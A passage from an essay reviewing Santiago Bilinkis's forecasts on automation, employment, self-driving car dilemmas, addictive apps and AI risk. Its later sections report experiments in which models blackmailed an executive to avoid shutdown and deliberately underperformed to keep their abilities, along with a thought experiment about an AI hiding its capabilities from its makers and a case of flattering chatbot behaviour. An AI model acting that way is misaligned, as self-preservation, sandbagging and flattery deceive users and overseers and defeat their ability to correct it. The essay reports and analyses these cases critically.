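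Bilinkis also complained that people were still choosing nineteenth-century careers while the world lacked engineers and systems analysts. According to the thesis passages, Argentina needed 10,000 engineers a year and produced between 3,000 and 5,000, and the share of University of Buenos Aires students choosing exact sciences and engineering fell from 11 per cent in 1992 to 8 per cent in 2011. His implied advice to study these fields was sound for about a decade. But a shortage of graduates did not necessarily mean a shortage of programmers. Adamini (2024), in *En el sector informático argentino*, found that software jobs grew while the number of computing graduates stayed stable, and that workers in the industry thought experience counted for more than a degree.

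AI now writes much of the code in leading technology companies, and beginners seem to have suffered first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain part of the fall. Bilinkis's first example of poor planning was the choice of a degree, but a student who followed his advice in 2020 graduated into a worse market than one who followed it in 2014.

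Bilinkis later switched from recommending particular careers to recommending general skills. In a talk reported by El Cronista, he compared preparing for unknown jobs to qualifying for the Olympics and learning your event by lottery five minutes before the start. He recommended becoming a "centaur", a person who works in partnership with a machine. The term comes from chess, where Garry Kasparov promoted contests between human-machine pairs after losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Bilinkis said such pairs generally beat both the best people and the best computers.

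That was true for some years, but chess programs became so strong that a human partner now adds little. Medicine, his other main example, has the same problem. Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave fifty doctors a set of difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it 74, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90. Bilinkis had called ego the biggest obstacle to such partnerships, and the doctors may have trusted their own first diagnosis too much. But employers have a reason to drop the person if the partnership performs worse than the machine alone.

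He thought empathy would keep doctors necessary anyway, because he would rather hear bad news from a person than read it on a printed ticket. Many patients surely agree, but doctors' advantage in empathy is less secure in writing. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) found in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses* that health professionals rated 45 per cent of a chatbot's answers to online medical questions as empathetic, compared with 5 per cent of doctors' answers. The doctors were volunteers replying briefly on a public forum, so the comparison favours the chatbot.

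### Will there be enough work?

In the La Nación talk, Bilinkis said that jobs as we know them would disappear within ten years and that completely new ones would replace them. He gave the talk no earlier than October 2017, when Google published AlphaGo Zero, so the ten years will end in late 2027 at the earliest. The forecast also leaves a lot of room for interpretation, because a job can change beyond recognition while the same person keeps it.

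American figures show change without mass unemployment. Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or they may stop hiring, which layoff counts don't include. Goldman sees AI weighing on marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Bilinkis considered telemarketers the most threatened workers, and their work is close to marketing and customer service.

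In Argentina he told the audience that their country led the world in the share of jobs that robots would replace. But in World Bank figures quoted by Grandinetti, 64 per cent of Argentine jobs were at risk, compared with 69 per cent in India and Ecuador and 77 per cent in China. Official unemployment in Argentina was 6.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, close to the 6.9 per cent reported at the end of 2014. However, the older statistics are unreliable, and recessions and inflation affect the rate far more than robots do.

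Such percentages measure exposure, meaning how much of a job a machine could technically do. The best-known estimate, also cited in the thesis passages, is that 47 per cent of American employment is at high risk of automation. It comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They and other researchers judged by hand whether machines could do each of 70 occupations, and Frey and Osborne then trained an algorithm on those judgements and applied it to 702 occupations. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, put the figure at 9 per cent, based on the tasks individual workers actually do, which vary a lot within an occupation.

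Workers keep even fully exposed jobs if machines cost more than they do. According to Grandinetti, Argentina had only 16 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2015, against 531 in South Korea, so its factories had automated little despite the World Bank's figure of 64 per cent. Cheaper production can also increase demand enough to keep people employed. *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Paweł Gmyrek, Hernan Winkler and Santiago Garganta, 2024) estimated that generative AI affects between 26 and 38 per cent of jobs in the region in some way but could fully automate only 2 to 5 per cent.

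History partly supports the optimists. The Inter-American Development Bank's *el fantasma del desempleo tecnologico* notes that printing replaced copyists and machines replaced masses of labourers, yet people still found work. The passages in Grandinetti acknowledge this pattern and give the best reason for thinking it could end. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories, and then to shops and offices, each time relying more on their minds. If machines can also do the mental work, it isn't obvious where people would go next. The employment figures of 2026 can't settle that, because most firms have barely begun to use AI. Fortune reports that only a quarter of American businesses use it.

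Bilinkis proposed sharing out the work. If society can produce the same wealth with half the work, he said, it could distribute the work instead of the money. La Nación's subheading presents halved employment as a prediction, but his statement was conditional. He preferred sharing work to a universal income because most listeners he polled on the radio said they couldn't be happy with an allowance and no possibility of ever working again. Shorter hours would leave time for relationships and hobbies.

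Producing the same wealth in half the hours means doubling output per hour. At 2 per cent growth a year that takes 35 years, and doing it in ten requires about 7 per cent. People would keep their incomes only if hourly pay doubled too, so there would still be a dispute over who receives the income from the machines. The remaining work would also be hard to share between occupations. If AI removes most of the work in call centres and none of it in nursing, the call-centre workers can't simply take half the nurses' shifts.

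A more modest version is already law in Chile, which is cutting the standard working week from 45 hours to 40 in steps between 2024 and 2028 without reducing pay.

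## What dangers did Bilinkis see, and how did his view change?

Bilinkis worried about more than jobs. His course at Singularity University had covered the risks of new technologies, so he probably knew the arguments about catastrophe when he wrote *Pasaje al futuro*. In his interview with El Cronista around that time, he talked about more immediate problems, namely how much Google was buying and whom a driverless car should protect.

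### Google's purchases

Bilinkis told El Cronista that Google understood what was coming better than anyone, and he called the company "temible" (fearsome). He said it had bought the most advanced robotics companies in the world, including makers of war robots, as well as AI companies whose work nobody outside knew about. He said Facebook was now competing with Google for such purchases, while Apple was improving its screens and leaving its money in the bank.

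Bilinkis expressed admiration as much as alarm. Apple fares worst in his comparison because it failed to prepare, and he didn't say what he feared Google would do.

Google gained little from buying robotics companies. It bought Boston Dynamics, whose walking robots the US military had helped fund, in December 2013 and agreed to sell it in 2017. The AI companies mattered much more. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London firm then known mainly for a program that taught itself to play Atari games, and DeepMind now leads Google's AI work. But the purchase didn't give Google a monopoly, partly because other people feared that too. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December.

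The worry about weapons has also lasted. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in February 2025.

### The car that might sacrifice its owner

Bilinkis also worried about cars programmed to minimise the number of deaths in an accident, even if the driver dies.

Suppose a driverless car comes round a bend and can't stop in time to avoid five people in the road. Going straight on would kill them, and swerving into a wall would kill its one passenger. A human driver would have less than a second and would act on reflex, so few people would blame them for either outcome. The driverless car's response depends on design choices its engineers made months earlier, with time to think, for every car of that model. If they designed it to minimise deaths, it swerves.

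A rule that cars should minimise deaths makes everyone a little safer on average, because people who ride in cars also cross roads. But each buyer is safest if their own car protects its passenger and everybody else's minimises deaths. If all buyers think this way, nobody buys a car that minimises deaths, even though they would be safer on average if everyone did.

A government could require the rule, but that might cost lives. In an invented example, human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, driverless cars that protect their passengers would cause 20 if everyone used them, and driverless cars that minimise deaths would cause 18. If the rule led more than about 2.4 per cent of buyers to keep driving themselves, more people would die with it than without it. The survey by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan suggests that this danger is real, because people said they would be less likely to buy a driverless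 car if the government imposed such a rule.

The interviewer asked Bilinkis whether he would buy a car that didn't put his own safety first. He replied that people would have to make decisions like that within ten years, and moved on to artificial body parts. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, was less careful and said the company's cars would save the people inside. After an outcry, Mercedes's parent company said neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

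In practice, a self-driving car can rarely predict with certainty that one action will kill five people and another will kill one, and braking hard is nearly always its best option. The same conflict arises more often in small choices, such as how close to pass a cyclist in order to stay further from a lorry, which shift risk from one person to another without anyone noticing.

### Companies that compete with sleep

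By 2019 Bilinkis had turned to technology people already carried in their pockets. At an awards event around the launch of his second book, *Guía para sobrevivir al presente* ("Guide to surviving the present"), he said that a group of companies had understood how the human mind works and learned to make users do what suited the companies. El Cronista reports that he called users naive and said the companies were selling them *buzones* (letterboxes), an Argentine idiom for conning gullible people.

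He explained the business in an article for Revista BCR. An ordinary sale has a buyer, a seller and a product, and he asked which of these a person is when using Facebook, Instagram, YouTube or Gmail. In exchange for the service, users give the company their attention and personal information. The buyers are advertisers, who pay the company for that attention. The company uses the personal information to target each advertisement, and the more time users spend on the screen, the more advertising it can sell.

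Netflix made its money from subscriptions, but it still needed people to keep watching because those who stop tend to cancel. Bilinkis told a sixth-grade class that Netflix's main competitor was their sleep rather than HBO. Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, had told investors much the same in 2017.

His figure for the damage is less convincing. He said people spent at least twelve hours a day on such content, but he counted e-mail and WhatsApp, and therefore much of an office worker's day. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated from an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. That supports Bilinkis on a large part of the time people spend on social media, but less than half.

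He wanted to "empower" users by teaching them how the apps work, which was expecting a lot from people he had just called naive. In the same experiment, participants who got a tool for limiting their own future use cut it by about 16 per cent. That is a real effect, but it leaves most of the problem in place.

Bilinkis later told Multiverses that when he thought in 2014 about technology changing people's lives, he hadn't expected companies to use algorithms and personal data to get people to act against their own interests. This is his clearest admission that he had missed something, though he was talking about the book's mood and did not withdraw any particular forecast.

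### "Artificial" and the fear of love

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI Bilinkis's main subject. In 2023 he published *Artificial* with the neuroscientist Mariano Sigman. The publisher describes the book as reflections on the origins, uses and risks of AI, not "oráculos o vaticinios" (oracles or predictions). It compares AI to Aladdin's lamp and asks what humanity will do with it.

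Sigman and Bilinkis argue in the book that machines can surpass the people who design and train them, just as a pupil can surpass a teacher. They call it a fallacy to take comfort in this human role, as some readers do. Neural networks can pick out features that people can't distinguish, and can discover things nobody taught them. The argument is right about ability, but it doesn't show that a more capable machine would be dangerous, because a brilliant pupil may still share the teacher's aims.

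Talking to Multiverses that year, Bilinkis added a general reason to expect such machines. People have built machines that move faster, see further and remember more than they do, and he knew of nothing in physics that makes intelligence an exception. He also thought AI could be dangerous long before it got that far, and he was more concerned about people using it against other people than about robots with machine guns.

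His main example was the history of nuclear weapons. In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it didn't use its lead to stop other countries from building one. Several later did, and each held back from attacking because it would have been destroyed in return. Bilinkis feared that whichever country reached very powerful AI first, the United States or China, would conclude from this history that it should use the AI at once to keep the other from catching up. He said he was pessimistic about "human stupidity" more than about computer intelligence.

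The comparison is useful but has a weak point. A country can count and test bombs, but it would be hard to know how large a lead in AI is or whether it is enough to disarm a nuclear power. That uncertainty gives the leader a reason to wait, but it may give a rival a reason to strike before the lead grows. Bilinkis still took the subject seriously in July 2026, when he told the Argentine news site MDZ that AI would be one of the main means of applying pressure in geopolitical disputes.

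His most original worry was that a machine could control people by making them fall in love. His starting example was TikTok, which shows a new user fairly random videos for three or four days while recording what the user watches, skips, likes and shares. Then the videos suddenly become very hard to stop watching. Bilinkis thought a machine could learn in the same way what makes a particular person fall in love. He thought people were most vulnerable then, so a machine could control them without violence. He compared this to catching a less intelligent animal with a trap.

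A company can do this even if its machines have no desires of their own. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too much. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback such as users' thumbs-up ratings. People like praise, so the training produced more of it. This is close to the process Bilinkis described, but the motive was commercial and the flattery was clumsy enough that users complained.

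He also asked whether AI would be like a car, which lets people stop exercising, or like a bicycle, which takes them further while they still do the work. The answer seems to depend on the product. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. After the researchers took the AI away, students who had used an ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent worse than students who had worked without AI, while those who had used a version that gave hints instead of answers did about as well.

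Even so, Bilinkis told Multiverses that he was "not that pessimistic". People can't get rid of their biases, but they can know about them and act against their instincts. He compared the moment to queuing for a roller coaster, when a person should be both frightened and excited.

### Machines that hide what they can do

In 2023 Bilinkis also used a thought experiment that he said came from his book. A person who wakes up as a prisoner, with strangers moving around them, would be sensible to pretend to be asleep while watching and counting the guards. A conscious computer might do the same, so its makers could miss the moment when it became conscious.

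By July 2025, Bilinkis could support his warnings with experiments. *Los Verdaderos Peligros De La IA (y Cómo Te Afectan)* (Bilinkis and Morris, 2025), a 22-minute video essay, covers artificial friends, faked recordings, chatbots that feed delusions, synthetic art and machines that deceive. In its description, Bilinkis and Morris call for more awareness and an end to "ceguera optimista" (optimistic blindness). Their sources include warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI.

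According to a machine-made summary, Video Highlight's *El lado oscuro de la IA*, the video describes a case from the AI company Anthropic in which a model resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. In that test, reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's e-mail. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in about 80 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the result shows that such a model can resort to blackmail under pressure but doesn't show how often this would happen in a real office.

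The summary also mentions a model that underperformed on purpose to avoid losing its abilities. That matches an experiment in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research. They let models read a document saying that the developers would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored highly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 99 per cent to 34 per cent. This behaviour is like that of the prisoner who pretends to be asleep, and it does not require consciousness.

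The case is important because the argument about pupils and teachers lacked evidence. The case gives some evidence that a capable machine may act against its makers' wishes, and that a test may fail to reveal this.

Other parts of the video, at least in summary, go further than the evidence. According to the summary, AI accounts in a University of Zurich experiment on the forum Reddit were six times more persuasive than trained human debaters. The researchers' draft, which they never formally published, reported that the accounts persuaded people three to six times as often as human commenters did. The summary also presents a 15 per cent probability that Claude Opus 4 has some basic consciousness as the result of an independent test. The number seems to come from a personal estimate that Kyle Fish, an Anthropic researcher, gave before that model's release.

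The section on art comes closest to revisiting a forecast from 2014. It notes that people had expected AI to excel at routine work, but that AI turned out to be good at creative work too. Bilinkis himself had told El Cronista that creativity would be the last ability machines mastered, but the summary presents the mistake as everyone's.

### Loss of control

Bilinkis's language became much stronger in 2026, though his older concerns remained. In January, he was still talking about addictive feeds, flattering chatbots, regulation and the risk of living inside systems that decide for people (Bilinkis, 2026, *Santiago Bilinkis con Pedro Rosemblat*). By October, he was warning that AI could become one of the greatest risks to humanity. *No quisiera estar en el lugar de nuestros hijos* (Aponte, 2026) reports that he wouldn't want to be in our children's place and couldn't imagine what the world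 would be like in two years. *¿Cómo la IA podría matarnos a todos?* (Gallardo) reports that he also explained on an Argentine streaming channel how AI might kill everyone.

Bilinkis's view of forecasting changed greatly. He once gave El Cronista dates five, ten and twenty years ahead, but later he could barely predict what would come next. *Pasaje al futuro* apparently recommended imagining "the film" of the future instead of studying the photo, and Bilinkis has not said that this method was wrong. Fleiderman (2026) reports in *Bilinkis sobre la IA* that he finds planning harder because AI speeds up change. Kurzweil expects the singularity to have the same effect, so Bilinkis's pessimism about forecasting is consistent with the theory that once made him hopeful.

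Bilinkis put the argument about control most directly in November, when he said that if people create a species or creature more intelligent than themselves, it is ridiculous to think that they will set the rules. Yet Hadad (2026), in *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros*, also reports him saying that there is still time to debate limits on AI. The two statements are consistent only if the limits are set before such a creature exists. He also wants rules against using AI for disinformation or computer attacks, but these apply to people and would do little about a machine that can ignore its makers. To address that danger, governments would have to restrict what companies build.

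"Ridiculous" is too strong, because less intelligent parties sometimes control more intelligent ones, as when voters dismiss a government of experts. Engineers can also shape a machine's aims in a way that nobody can shape those of another species. But voters succeed because the experts depend on institutions that other people run, and a machine that could copy itself, earn money and persuade people would depend on others much less. The disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can give such a machine the right aims and check that they have succeeded. The blackmail and arithmetic experiments are reasons to doubt that they can.

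In the July interview with MDZ, Bilinkis complained that 80 per cent of people made no use of AI or only very basic use, and that most hadn't noticed the move from chatbots to agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools. In 2023 he had given Multiverses the same percentage for Latin Americans who had never tried AI, so it is probably a rough impression. He hasn't told people to stop using AI, and this is compatible with his fears. As with the driverless car, what is best for each person may differ from what is best for everyone. A worker gains by learning to use AI even if the world would be safer with slower progress.

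He also remains hopeful about medicine. In the October interview with Fleiderman, he praised advances in biotechnology and said he was betting on extending the years of youth to allow more time for medical advances. De Grey's argument for a thousand-year life relies on the same reasoning.
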